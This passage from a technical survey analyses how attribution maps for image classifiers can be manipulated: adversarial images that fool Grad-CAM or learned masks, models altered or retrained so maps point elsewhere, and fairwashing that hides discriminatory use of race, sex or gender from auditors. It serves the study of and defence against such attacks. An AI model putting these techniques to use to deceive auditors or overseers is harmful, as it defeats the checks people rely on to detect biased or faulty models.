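The main tests used two classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, with 1,000 ImageNet photographs that each classifier labeled correctly. The four attribution methods were the input gradient, class activation mapping (CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM), meaningful perturbation, and Dabkowski and Gal's trained mask network. For each photograph, the attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class.

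When the attack also had to control a learned mask, it still produced the chosen class for 98% of images on ResNet-50 and 96% on DenseNet-169. With the other three methods, it did so for every image.

In the first test, the target was the map of the untouched photograph. The table compares the average L1 distance per pixel from that map on ResNet-50 with the distance for ordinary adversarial images, which are made only to change the prediction.

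| Method | Ordinary adversarial image | Image that also targets the map |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Meaningful perturbation | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mask network | 0.22 | 0.01 |

For meaningful perturbation, the steered mask had an intersection over union of 0.65 with the original mask, compared with 0.21 for the mask of an ordinary adversarial image. If the masks cover equal areas, the steered mask shares about 79% of its pixels with the original, and the ordinary adversarial image's mask shares about 35%. Zhang and colleagues count a map as plausible if its intersection over union is above 0.5, a threshold they borrow from object detection.

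These masks would probably pass a quick visual check, which makes Fong and Vedaldi's result much less reassuring. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the masks would also fool the network that reached 93.6%. A trained detector might pick up differences that a person would miss.

The attack also worked on a competition-winning classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven diseases, with an average overlap above 0.62 for all four methods. A doctor could therefore see a wrong diagnosis with much the same map as before. When Zhang and colleagues shifted pixels slightly instead of changing their values, the masks seemed harder to manipulate than the other maps.

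In the main tests, input gradients had the lowest overlap of the four methods. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it is hard to change a prediction without disturbing the gradients that control it. They argue this for the case of integrated gradients, where the attributions add up to the output minus the baseline's output. If both images use the same baseline, the sums of their maps must differ by exactly as much as their outputs do, so an attack that raises a probability from 0 to 1 has to change the map by at least 1 in total. This limit is weak, because a total change of 1 can be invisible when spread over 150,528 values, and it requires no change to the map when an attack leaves the output the same.

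### Putting the mask somewhere arbitrary

To imitate the original map, an attacker only has to keep it from changing. In a harder test on ResNet-50, the target map was a solid rectangle or circle with a random shape, angle and position, unrelated to the photograph. The classifier still predicted the attacker's chosen wrong class for 99% of images with meaningful perturbation and 100% with the other methods. The table gives the average L1 distances of the resulting maps.

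| Method | Distance to the chosen patch | Distance to the original map |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| CAM | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Meaningful perturbation | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Mask network | 0.07 | 0.49 |

After the attack, the masks were on average 0.15 away from the patches and 0.42 away from the original masks. By the triangle inequality, the original masks were at least 0.42 − 0.15 = 0.27 away from the patches on average. The attack therefore reduced the average distance to the patches by at least 44%, and probably more.

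For gradients, the same calculation gives a starting distance of at least 0.06. This bound is below the final distance of 0.10, so these averages alone do not prove that the gradient maps moved towards the patch. An almost black map would also score well against a small patch. Zhang and colleagues report that the maps looked similar to their targets for every method, but for gradients that conclusion relies on the pictures. A mask is harder to attack in principle, but the numerical evidence that it can be steered towards an arbitrary shape is better than the evidence for gradients.

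In a further test, the target map came from a photograph of a third class, different from both the image's true class and the wrong class the classifier assigned to it. The attack changed the prediction every time, and the maps again looked much like their targets.

### Fooling one method rarely fools another

Zhang and colleagues had made each set of images to imitate the original map under one method. They then computed the other methods' maps for the same images. The next table shows the average distances from the original maps on ResNet-50. Each row is a set of images, and each column is the method used to inspect them.

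| Images made to fool | Meaningful perturbation | Gradient | CAM | Mask network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful perturbation | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Gradient | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| CAM | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Mask network | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| The classifier alone | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The attack works well only against the method it was made for. Images made to fool the other methods brought the learned masks slightly closer to the originals than ordinary adversarial images did, with distances of 0.18 to 0.22 instead of 0.28. But images made to fool meaningful perturbation gave the other methods more abnormal maps than ordinary adversarial images did, and the mask network's maps changed most, by 0.74.

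Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that each method captures only part of the classifier's behaviour. The gradient covers small changes, CAM covers the last layer's features, and a learned mask covers the response to deletion. To fool one method, an attacker needs to make only that part look normal. Someone who checks several kinds of map would be harder to deceive, unless the attacker targets them all at once, which Zhang and colleagues left for later work.

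They also retrained the mask network with attacked images, rewarding it for giving these images different maps from those of the clean originals. The attack could no longer produce ordinary-looking maps, and the maps of clean images hardly changed. Meaningful perturbation can't be defended this way because it has no trained parameters of its own.

### These attacks also change the prediction

All the images in these experiments were meant to receive a wrong label. This result therefore differs in kind from the one for gradients, where Dombrowski and colleagues replaced the map while keeping the classifier's whole output nearly constant.

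The difference matters most in the random-patch test. A mask for the new class shows which region supports that class, and the attacker can put the evidence for it inside the patch. If deleting the patch makes the new class's probability collapse, the mask is correct for the altered image, even though the attacker controlled it.

A limited literature search found no experiment that steers a learned mask while keeping the prediction fixed, though one may exist. The later attack in *Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023) covers meaningful perturbation but again changes the prediction.

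In principle, nothing rules out such an attack on a learned mask. The two-pixel classifier from the previous section scores an image by the larger of its two pixel values. With a penalty of 0.1 for each pixel kept, the preservation game minimizes the total penalty minus the score of the masked image. For the image (1.001, 1), keeping only the first pixel gives 0.1 − 1.001 = −0.901, and keeping only the second gives −0.900, so the best mask keeps the first. For the image (1, 1.001), the best mask keeps only the second pixel, although the classifier's score for the full image is still 1.001.

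The deletion game, which Fong and Vedaldi use by default, gives the same mask for both images because it must delete both pixels to lower the score. It is vulnerable when a classifier instead needs both of two regions and a tiny change to the image could change which one it deletes. Only an experiment could show how often such near-ties occur in photographs and whether an attacker could find them.

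### A patch that causes the error but stays dark

If a change covers the whole image, nobody knows which region the map should highlight afterwards. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, avoided this problem by confining the change to a 64-by-64-pixel square in one corner, about 8.2% of the image. They could alter the pixels inside the square by any amount, so the change is plainly visible. Since the rest of the photograph is untouched, the square must cause any new prediction.

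Patches of this kind were already known to fool classifiers, but Grad-CAM normally highlights them. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with a VGG-19 network, an ordinary patch contained 76.26% of the heatmap's total brightness. Subramanya and colleagues optimised the patch with an added penalty for brightness inside it, which cut the share to 6.80%, less than the 8.2% a uniform map would have there. The patch's success rate at producing the chosen class also fell, from 99.98% to 77.88%. On two other networks, the new patches produced the chosen class in more than 90% of images, with 5.3% and 8.2% of the heatmap inside the patch.

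Hiding the patch was easier than moving the highlight to a chosen place. When Subramanya and colleagues put the patch in the top-left corner and tried to move the highlight to the top-right, the top-right corner's share of the map rose from 1.65% to only 7.57%, slightly less than it would have in a uniform map.

They then tested whether patches made to hide from Grad-CAM also stay hidden from occlusion, sliding a small black box over the image. They used a data set with 20 classes and a network trained with object outlines to give better Grad-CAM maps. The patch's share of the occlusion map was 31.59%, compared with 80.44% for an ordinary patch. This is a partial success, since the patch covers 8% of the image but still receives nearly a third of the map.

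Occlusion may be easy to mislead here because its black box is much smaller than the patch. If the rest of the patch is enough to support the wrong class, covering one small piece barely lowers the score, which is the saturation problem again. A learned mask can delete the whole patch at once, leaving the original photograph with a blurred corner, and the wrong class should then disappear. That suggests a deletion mask would do better, though a smaller deletion elsewhere might also destroy the prediction. Subramanya and colleagues did not test learned masks.

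### What theory guarantees for methods that remove parts of the image

Occlusion belongs to a larger family of removal-based methods, which hide parts of an image and combine the resulting predictions into a map. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved a limit on how far such maps can move when the image changes by $\delta$:

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \ \le\ 2\sqrt{d}\; L\; \|\delta\|_2$$

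Here $d$ is the number of pixels or regions that receive an attribution score, and $L$ is the classifier's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the image. The limit holds for occlusion and Shapley values, and it is half as large for RISE, the random-mask method.

If occlusion replaces the hidden region with a fixed colour, the prediction on a partly hidden image changes by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. Each number in the map is the difference between two predictions, so it changes by at most twice that. Combining $d$ such changes gives the factor $\sqrt{d}$. The bound is looser for methods that fill the hidden region to match the rest of the image, because the fill may change with the image too.

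The speed at which the output changes matters here, whereas for gradients it is the speed at which the slope changes. The two-pixel classifier's output never changes faster than the image does, but its slope jumps at the corner. The table compares four kinds of map for this classifier, with zero as the replacement value.

| Map | Image (1.001, 1) | Image (1, 1.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
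| Occlusion | (0.001, 0) | (0, 0.001) |
| Shapley values | (0.501, 0.500) | (0.500, 0.501) |
| RISE | (1.001, 1.0005) | (1.0005, 1.001) |

The raw values of all three removal-based maps hardly change, as the theorem requires. But most software rescales a map to full brightness before displaying it, which the theorem doesn't cover, and after rescaling, the occlusion map flips as completely as the gradient.

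The limit also gives little protection to a classifier that is vulnerable to adversarial examples. If a change $\delta$ can raise a probability from 0 to 1, then $L\|\delta\|_2$ is at least 1 and the limit for occlusion is at least $2\sqrt{d}$. No occlusion map of a probability can change by more than that anyway, because each of its numbers lies between −1 and 1. Lin and colleagues describe their limits as conservative and conclude that the robustness of these maps depends largely on the robustness of the model. In their experiments, networks trained with a stronger penalty on large weights had more stable maps, but the changes to the images were random, not adversarial.

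The theorem doesn't cover learned masks. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) classifies meaningful perturbation as a removal-based method, but the theorem's proof requires a map that is a fixed weighted sum of predictions, and a learned mask is instead the mask that minimizes an objective. In the preservation game above, each mask's objective value changed by no more than 0.001, but a different mask then had the lowest value.

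A newer comparison, *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025), gives guarantees for individual pixels. It computes maps for 100 noisy copies of an image and records whether each pixel ranks among the most important. If clearly more than 75% of the copies agree on a pixel, it guarantees that no change to the image up to a certain size will alter the majority result for that pixel. The guarantee applies to the majority result, not to the map of a single image.

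They tested 12 methods, not including meaningful perturbation, on 100 ImageNet images and five classifiers. For maps computed at the input pixels, RISE had the largest share of pixels with a guarantee, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation, while the input gradient and integrated gradients had almost none. Occlusion did much worse than RISE, so hiding parts of the image is not enough to make a map stable. Averaging over many random masks seems to help. The standard guarantee covers only changes with a total length of up to 0.10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the changes that Zhang and colleagues allowed can be about 120 times as long.

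## Can two models that give identical answers have different maps?

An attacker can also change the model instead of the images. In the strictest version, the new model must give the same class probabilities as the old one for every possible input, not just for the photographs in a data set. Rewiring a network's units without changing the function it computes leaves the gradient unchanged, because a derivative depends only on that function. But models with identical probabilities can have different class scores or represent the same picture with different numbers, and either difference can completely change some maps.

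### Shifting the pixels and cancelling the shift

One network may represent black as 0 and white as 1, while another uses −1 and 0. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, add a fixed array $m$ to every image and adjust the network to compensate. A unit in the first layer computes $w^T x + b$ before its ReLU. If its bias becomes $b - w^T m$, then

$$w^T(x+m) + (b - w^T m) = w^T x + b$$

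The first layer produces the same values as before, so the model's output is the same. Only the first layer's biases have changed, not any of the weights.

If we subtract 1 from both pixels, we must add a bias of 3 to the two-pixel classifier $2x_1 + x_2$ to keep its output the same. The table compares the maps for an image with a dark first pixel and a bright second one.

| | Original encoding | Shifted encoding |
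|---|---|---|
| Image | (0.1, 0.9) | (−0.9, −0.1) |
| Score | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (0.2, 0.9) | (−1.8, −0.1) |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | (0.2, 0.9) | (−1.8, −0.1) |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.9) |

The raw gradient stays the same because adding a constant to a pixel does not affect the slope. Gradient times input changes because it multiplies the slope by the pixel's value, which is now different.

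Integrated gradients depends on the difference between the image and the baseline. If the baseline shifts with the images, $m$ cancels in that difference, and every picture on the path gets the same output as before. A black baseline shifts with the images here, since black moves from 0 to −1. A baseline of zero stays fixed, so it now represents a white picture instead of a black one.

Kindermans and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, with a small network that reached 98.3% accuracy under both encodings. Raw gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two encodings, but gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave different ones. SmoothGrad was as sensitive to the shift as whichever method it averaged.

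The black baseline is not always safe, because $m$ can differ from pixel to pixel. Kindermans and colleagues shifted the images by a checkerboard pattern and, as before, used a uniform image of the lowest pixel value as the black baseline. This baseline lacked the checkerboard that a correctly shifted one would have contained, so the pattern appeared in the map.

They also computed a shift that produces a chosen map $t$ for one image under gradient times input:

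$$m = \frac{t}{\nabla f(x)} - x$$

The division is pixel by pixel, and multiplying $x + m$ by the gradient gives $t$. When the target was a hand-drawn cat and the shift was limited to 0.3 per pixel to keep the digit visible, a cat appeared in the digit's map. It also appeared with layer-wise relevance propagation and with integrated gradients under both baselines.

Kindermans and colleagues concede that anyone who looked at that map would notice the cat. Harmless shifts are probably a more common problem. Subtracting the average training image, as Simonyan and colleagues did, is one such shift. Two teams could therefore publish the same classifier with different conventions and accidentally get different maps.

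### Adding one function to every score

The raw gradient survives a change of encoding, but if it is the gradient of a class score, it is open to another change. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function $g(x)$ to the score of every class, so that $\tilde S_c(x) = S_c(x) + g(x)$. The softmax then gives

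$$\tilde P_c = \frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\, e^{S_c}}{e^{g} \sum_k e^{S_k}} = P_c$$

The probabilities are the same for every image, but the gradient of every score has changed:

$$\nabla \tilde S_c = \nabla S_c + \nabla g$$

Take two classes with scores $(2x_1,\ 0)$, let $g = 10x_2$, and consider the image $(1, 1)$.

| | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | (2, 0) | (12, 10) |
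| Probability of the first class | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Gradient of the first score | (2, 0) | (2, 10) |
| Gradient of the probability | (0.21, 0) | (0.21, 0) |

The altered model's score map gives the second pixel five times the importance of the first, even though the second pixel has no effect on either model's probabilities.

An attacker who can choose $g$ can give an image $x_0$ any gradient $t$ by setting $g(x) = (t - \nabla S_c(x_0))^T x$. So the claim that maps "can be manipulated arbitrarily", which was too strong for small changes to the image, is correct for score gradients when the attacker can change the model. This $g$ adds the same pattern to every image's gradient. Setting $g = -S_c$ instead makes the score of class $c$ zero everywhere, so its map is blank for every image.

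The difference between the gradients of two classes can't change in this way, because $\nabla g$ cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

### Why ordinary score maps still find the object

If score gradients can be anything, it is puzzling that those of ordinary networks tend to point to the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest an explanation based on a different reading of the scores. Let

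$$p(x, c) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the total probability 1. This treats the classifier as a model of how likely each combination of image and class is. Dividing by the sum over all classes gives back the softmax, so the classifier's predictions fit this reading. If all classes are equally common, the score of class $c$ is the logarithm of $p(x \mid c)$ plus a constant, and its gradient describes which small changes would make the picture more typical of the class. Srinivas and Fleuret call this the implicit density model.

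Adding $g$ makes some pictures more likely and others less likely for all classes alike. The usual training loss depends only on the odds between classes, which $g$ doesn't change. The hypothesis is that score maps look sensible when the implicit density model happens to resemble the real distribution of images.

They tested this with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They trained one version with a penalty that improves the fit to the real distribution (score matching), another with a penalty that worsens it, and a third with a penalty only on long gradients. To judge each density model, they generated images by raising a class score step by step, then checked whether a separately trained classifier recognised them.

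| Training | Accuracy (%) | Generated pictures recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01 | 59.47 |
| Better fit | 72.20 | 72.75 |
| Worse fit | 74.87 | 16.40 |
| Short gradients | 76.60 | 80.07 |

They then replaced the pixels that each model's gradient map ranked lowest and measured how well the model still classified the images. The better-fit and short-gradient models did best, and the worse-fit model did worst. More surprisingly, the gradients of the two best models were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at identifying pixels that were unimportant to that network. These maps therefore seem to reflect the images at least as much as the network they are used to explain.

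The results are consistent with the hypothesis, but smoother gradients might explain the better maps without any role for the density. The score-matching penalty also discourages long gradients, and penalising long gradients alone gave the best generated pictures. Srinivas and Fleuret also leave open why ordinary training would produce a good density model. They advise against using score gradients.

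### A corner that attracts the map

Lerma and Lucas (2023) built such a model from VGG-19 in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. They summed the activations in the top-left cell of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to all 1,000 scores. In their examples, Grad-CAM should locate a football, a maze and a dog. The altered network's score maps highlight the upper left corner instead, while its probability maps are the same as before.

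Grad-CAM's standard formula averages the gradient over each feature map, so the alteration would give every feature map the same extra weight. This would brighten all places with high total activation rather than a fixed corner. The corner highlight fits a variant that multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell. With either formula, the score map changes while the probabilities stay the same.

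The maps can also be altered without an extra connection, by changing only the weights of the last layer. In many networks, this layer computes each score as a weighted sum of the averages of the feature maps. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) adds a number $\delta$ to the weight of one feature map in every class. All scores then rise by the same amount, and each class's map gains $\delta$ times that feature map. A developer could pick a feature map that responds to grass, say, and make the grass light up for every class while the architecture still looks normal.

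Further training would not remove the corner from the altered VGG-19, because the added term has no effect on the loss. Lerma and Lucas think the problem could also arise unintentionally, but that seems less likely for a large shift in the last layer's weights. For each feature, the loss's derivatives with respect to that feature's weights sum to zero across all classes, so plain gradient descent leaves the average of these weights at its random starting value. With 1,000 classes, that average is usually close to zero.

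The corner has no more effect on the altered network's probabilities than on the original's, whereas the horse classifier did use the source tag in the pictures.

### Differentiating the probability instead

The obvious reply is to compute the map from the class probability. If two models give the same probability for every input, its derivatives must also be the same. The chain rule shows how $g$ disappears:

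$$\nabla P_c = P_c \sum_k P_k\,(\nabla S_c - \nabla S_k)$$

Only differences between score gradients remain. Cai (2025) proves the same formula for Grad-CAM maps, before negative values are set to zero, in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*. Integrated gradients of a probability are also unaffected by $g$, though shifting the pixels can still change the map if the baseline is unsuitable.

Lerma and Lucas (2023) argue for using gradients of probabilities rather than scores in a companion paper, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* They note that training compares the correct labels with probabilities, not scores. For an image of class $c$, the gradient of the training loss is $-\nabla P_c / P_c$, so the gradient of $P_c$ alone captures a pixel's whole effect on the loss. Capturing it with scores would require the gradients of the scores for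 all classes.

The best-known drawback of using the probability is that its gradient vanishes when the classifier is confident. Cai shows a photograph of an axolotl, a salamander, that ResNet-18 recognises with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The score map highlights the animal, but the probability map does not. In principle, brightening the faint map would fix this, but single-precision arithmetic rounds such a probability to 1.

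Cai's remedy is to compute the map from $S_c + \log P_c$, which keeps the signal strong when the model is confident. However, adding $g$ to every score also adds $g$ to this sum, so the map can change while the probabilities stay the same, which could not happen when the map was computed from probabilities alone.

A better option is the gradient of the log-odds, $\log\frac{P_c}{1-P_c}$:

$$\nabla \log\frac{P_c}{1-P_c} = \nabla S_c - \sum_{k \neq c} \alpha_k \nabla S_k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{S_k}}{\sum_{j \neq c} e^{S_j}}$$

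The weights $\alpha_k$ add up to 1, so $\nabla g$ cancels. The gradient of this weighted contrast between classes equals $\nabla P_c$ divided by $P_c(1-P_c)$, the factor that makes the probability gradient vanish. In the two-pixel example, it is (2, 0) for both models. Wang and Wang proposed the contrast in 2022, and *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) repeated their experiments.

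One experiment changed each pixel value by up to 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction a map indicated. Following the contrast raised the probability and the accuracy, while following the score gradient raised the score. Each map therefore describes its own output, as expected of a derivative.

In another experiment, they used a bird classifier and images with at least two plausible species. They kept only the regions that Grad-CAM marked as positive for one species and blurred the rest, then calculated probabilities over only the top two species. When they kept the first species' regions, its average probability rose from 0.712 on the intact images to 0.747 with score maps and 0.858 with contrast maps. When they kept the second species' regions, its average probability rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with score maps and 0.759 with contrast maps.

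The contrast also changes what the map shows. If a beak raises the scores of all bird species equally, it doesn't affect the choice between them, so it disappears from the map. That suits someone who wants to know why the classifier chose one species over another, but not someone who wants to see everything that supports "bird". The contrast helps in Cai's example of a photograph of a cat and a dog, where the score map for "tiger cat" also highlights the dog and the probability map does not.

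Tests on unaltered networks haven't established whether scores or probabilities are the better output to use. Lerma and Lucas expect scores to work better for Grad-CAM, which suffers from vanishing gradients, and probabilities to work better for integrated gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the reverse for both families of methods, and mixed results for plain gradient methods.

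Oh and Noh avoid the softmax. They add a copy of the network's last layers and train it to give a separate yes-or-no answer for each class. Adding $g$ to these scores would change the answers, so $g$ can no longer be chosen freely. With Grad-CAM, the share of ImageNet images that were both correctly classified and correctly localised rose from 37.04% to 44.68% on VGG-16, but fell from 41.14% to 40.34% on ResNet-50. The maps also describe the added layers, which do not make the prediction the user wants explained.

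These remedies don't help if the probabilities agree only approximately. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of adding a fine ripple, $\epsilon \sin(\omega x)$, to the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\omega = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by 10.

### Masks on probabilities and masks on scores

For learned masks, too, the result depends on which output the method uses. In the deletion game, Fong and Vedaldi minimise the class probability of the altured image $\Phi(x_0; m)$ plus a penalty for the deleted area. The altered image is an ordinary input to the network, so two models that always agree give it the same probability, whatever the mask. The objective is therefore the same for both models, and so is the best mask. This also holds for the full method, because its penalty on rough masks and its random shifts do not depend on the model. The search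 also takes the same steps for both models if it uses the same starting mask and random shifts.

Fong and colleagues use the class score instead to find extremal perturbations, so their objective changes from $S_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$ to $S_c(\Phi(x_0; m)) + g(\Phi(x_0; m))$. In the two-pixel example, suppose a deleted pixel becomes zero.

| Pixels kept | Original score | Altered score | Probability in both models |
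|---|---|---|---|
| both | 2 | 12 | 0.881 |
| only the first | 2 | 2 | 0.881 |
| only the second | 0 | 10 | 0.5 |

If the mask can keep only one pixel, keeping the first maximises the original score, while keeping the second maximises the altered score. The smallest area that preserves the intact image's score also grows from one pixel to two. But a mask that maximises the probability keeps the first pixel in both models.

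Srinivas and Fleuret raise the same objection to tests that delete pixels and measure the fall in the score. Such a test, applied to the altered score, would also rank the second pixel as most important. They recommend measuring the fall in probability or accuracy instead.

A uniform shift in pixel values is less of a problem for masks that blur. The blurring weights add up to 1, so the blurred image shifts by the same amount as the original, and the two networks still give matching outputs. A checkerboard shift breaks this match because blurring smooths out the checkerboard, while the first layer's biases still compensate for the sharp pattern.

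The guarantee for probability masks also requires the two models to agree on half-blurred pictures. Two models that agree only on ordinary photographs can still give different masks.

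## Can a model be retrained so that its maps point elsewhere?

The models in the previous section agreed on every possible input, which is more than anyone can check. A regulator tests a classifier on a collection of photographs, so a developer who wants different maps only needs a model that does about as well on similar photographs, which further training can produce.

### A second term in the training loss

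Heo and colleagues start from a trained ImageNet network and continue training it with a loss that has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(w) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}}(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the network's weights. The first term is the usual classification loss, which is low when the network labels images correctly. The second is low when the maps look the way the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

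A ReLU network's flat pieces hinder attackers who change the image, but not those who change the weights. In the network $w_2 \max(0, w_1 x)$, the slope is $w_1 w_2$ when the unit is active, so adjusting either weight changes the map directly.

In the simplest version of the attack, every image gets the same target map $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{D}\,\|g(f_w, x_i) - t\|^2$$

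The sum runs over the $n$ training images, $D$ is the number of cells in the map, and $g(f_w, x_i)$ is the map for the image's true class. The target is 1 in a frame around the edge and 0 in the middle. The frame's thickness is a seventh of the picture's width, so it covers 24/49 of the area, or about half. Another version dims the cells that originally ranked highest, and a third moves the map's centre of mass. Ghorbani and colleagues did much the same by changing images.

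A more ambitious version swaps the maps of two classes, $a$ and $b$. For images that contain both objects, the loss compares the new map for $a$ with the old map for $b$, and the new map for $b$ with the old map for $a$. Heo and colleagues made 1,300 collages, each containing the classes African elephant and fire truck in varying positions, and kept 200 for testing.

### Pushing the map into the frame

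The table shows the results of aiming Grad-CAM maps at the frame. The success rates come from 10,000 random validation images and the accuracies from the whole ImageNet validation set.

| | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps moved to the frame (%) | 89.2 | 97.3 | 81.8 |
| Top-1 accuracy before (%) | 72.4 | 76.1 | 74.4 |
| Top-1 accuracy after (%) | 71.5 | 74.2 | 73.7 |

A map counts as moved if its mean squared difference from the target is at most 0.2. Heo and colleagues chose this threshold by comparing the differences with how the maps looked. A completely uniform map can't score below about 0.25, so the threshold isn't trivial to meet.

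Across all versions of the attack, top-1 accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 points, mostly by 1 to 3, and top-5 accuracy by at most 1.6. A retrained network can correct some old mistakes while making new ones, so it may disagree with the original on more images than these net drops suggest. Retraining probably didn't make the networks rely on the frame, though, because a pixel-removal check on one of them suggested that it still used much the same parts of the image as before.

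The manipulation was also hard to remove. When the researchers added random noise to the weights of a manipulated ResNet-50, its accuracy fell much as the original's did, and most of its maps stayed manipulated. They also manipulated the maps of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images, without reducing its accuracy or its resistance.

They then simulated the regulator's problem with a network that predicts income. Layer-wise relevance propagation gave high importance to race and sex. Retraining hid both features in the maps and left accuracy essentially unchanged. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues likewise modified a trained model so that many feature-importance methods no longer revealed its discriminatory use of a sensitive feature, with little loss of accuracy.

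### Do the other maps move too?

Heo and colleagues report that fooling one method also fools others to varying degrees. The frame attack's success rates under a second method vary widely.

| Method attacked | Method used to inspect | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | gradient | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.1 |
| Grad-CAM | relevance propagation | 5.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Relevance propagation | gradient | 66.8 | 81.1 | 88.2 |
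| Relevance propagation | Grad-CAM | 0.8 | 42.1 | 35.7 |

These gradient maps show derivatives with respect to the network's last convolutional layer or block, not the pixels, so the high rates are weak evidence about input gradients. After the Grad-CAM attack, comparing Grad-CAM with relevance propagation would usually have revealed a mismatch, as with the images that Zhang and colleagues made to fool a single method. However, a developer could add both maps to the loss.

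One experiment attacked the plain gradient on VGG19 and then inspected SmoothGrad's averaged maps. By the time these maps had visibly moved to the frame, the network had lost about 10 points of top-5 accuracy. Heo and colleagues conclude that methods that combine gradients from many points are much harder to fool. But the training loss contained the plain gradient map, not the SmoothGrad map, and a direct attack on SmoothGrad might reduce accuracy less.

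### Trading an elephant for a fire truck

A swap counts as successful for a class if the rank correlation of its new map with the other class's old map is at least 0.5 higher than with its own old map. The next table gives the success rates on the 200 test collages, each measured with the method under attack.

| Method attacked | Class | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | elephant | 1.0 | 76.0 | 4.0 |
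| Grad-CAM | fire truck | 70.0 | 87.5 | 0.0 |
| Relevance propagation | elephant | 94.5 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| Relevance propagation | fire truck | 95.0 | 31.5 | 0.0 |

The swap almost never worked on DenseNet-121, even though the researchers gave the map term a weight of 15 there, compared with 2 on the other networks. They suspect this is related to the network's complexity. The threshold is also strict. Some of DenseNet's maps spread over both objects and count as failures, but they could still mislead a viewer.

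Where the swap worked, it also appeared outside the collages. In a photograph of an elephant pulling a fire truck, which VGG19 labels "Indian elephant", the manipulated networks' maps highlight the truck. The manipulation may have reduced accuracy, however. On the VGG19 attacked through relevance propagation, accuracy on the 50 validation photographs of fire trucks fell from 94% to 78%. Heo and colleagues consider the two classes' accuracies similar to the originals, given so few images, but the relevance swap worked best on this network.

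### What the data fix and what they leave free

Suppose a camera always leaves the second of two pixels black, so $x_2 = 0$ in every image. Compare the classifiers $f = x_1$ and $\tilde f = x_1 + 10x_2$.

| | $f$ | $\tilde f$ |
|---|---|---|
| Score for (0.3, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Score for (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (1, 10) |
| Score for (0.3, 0.1), which never occurs | 0.3 | 1.3 |

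Testing on the camera's images could not distinguish the two models. But the second model's map assigns ten times as much importance to a pixel that never carries information as to the pixel that decides every prediction.

The first entry of the gradient is the same because the data fix it. If an image can change slightly in some direction $v$ and remain a possible image, both models must give the same scores along the way, so they also have the same slope in that direction:

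$$\nabla f(x)\cdot v = \nabla \tilde f(x)\cdot v$$

In directions that lead off the data manifold, the slope of the classifier's score can be anything. In photographs, the directions that stay on the manifold change many pixels together, as softer light does. The data determine the total effect of such a change on the score, but not the slope for each pixel, which is what a gradient map shows.

Computing the map from the class probability solved the problem of a shared shift in the scores, but it doesn't help here because the two models' probabilities differ away from the data. If the other class in the example has a score of 0, the gradient of the probability $P$ changes from $P(1-P)(1, 0)$ to $P(1-P)(1, 10)$.

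*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) gives the example of a bank whose loan model weights gender by 0.9 and income by 0.1, so the gradient exposes the discrimination. The bank then adds the applicant's taxes as a third feature. If everyone pays 40% of their income in taxes, the quantity $0.4\,x_{\text{income}} - x_{\text{taxes}}$ is zero for every applicant, and the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, and gender's share of the map drops from 90% to less than 0.1%.

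### How far the theorem reaches

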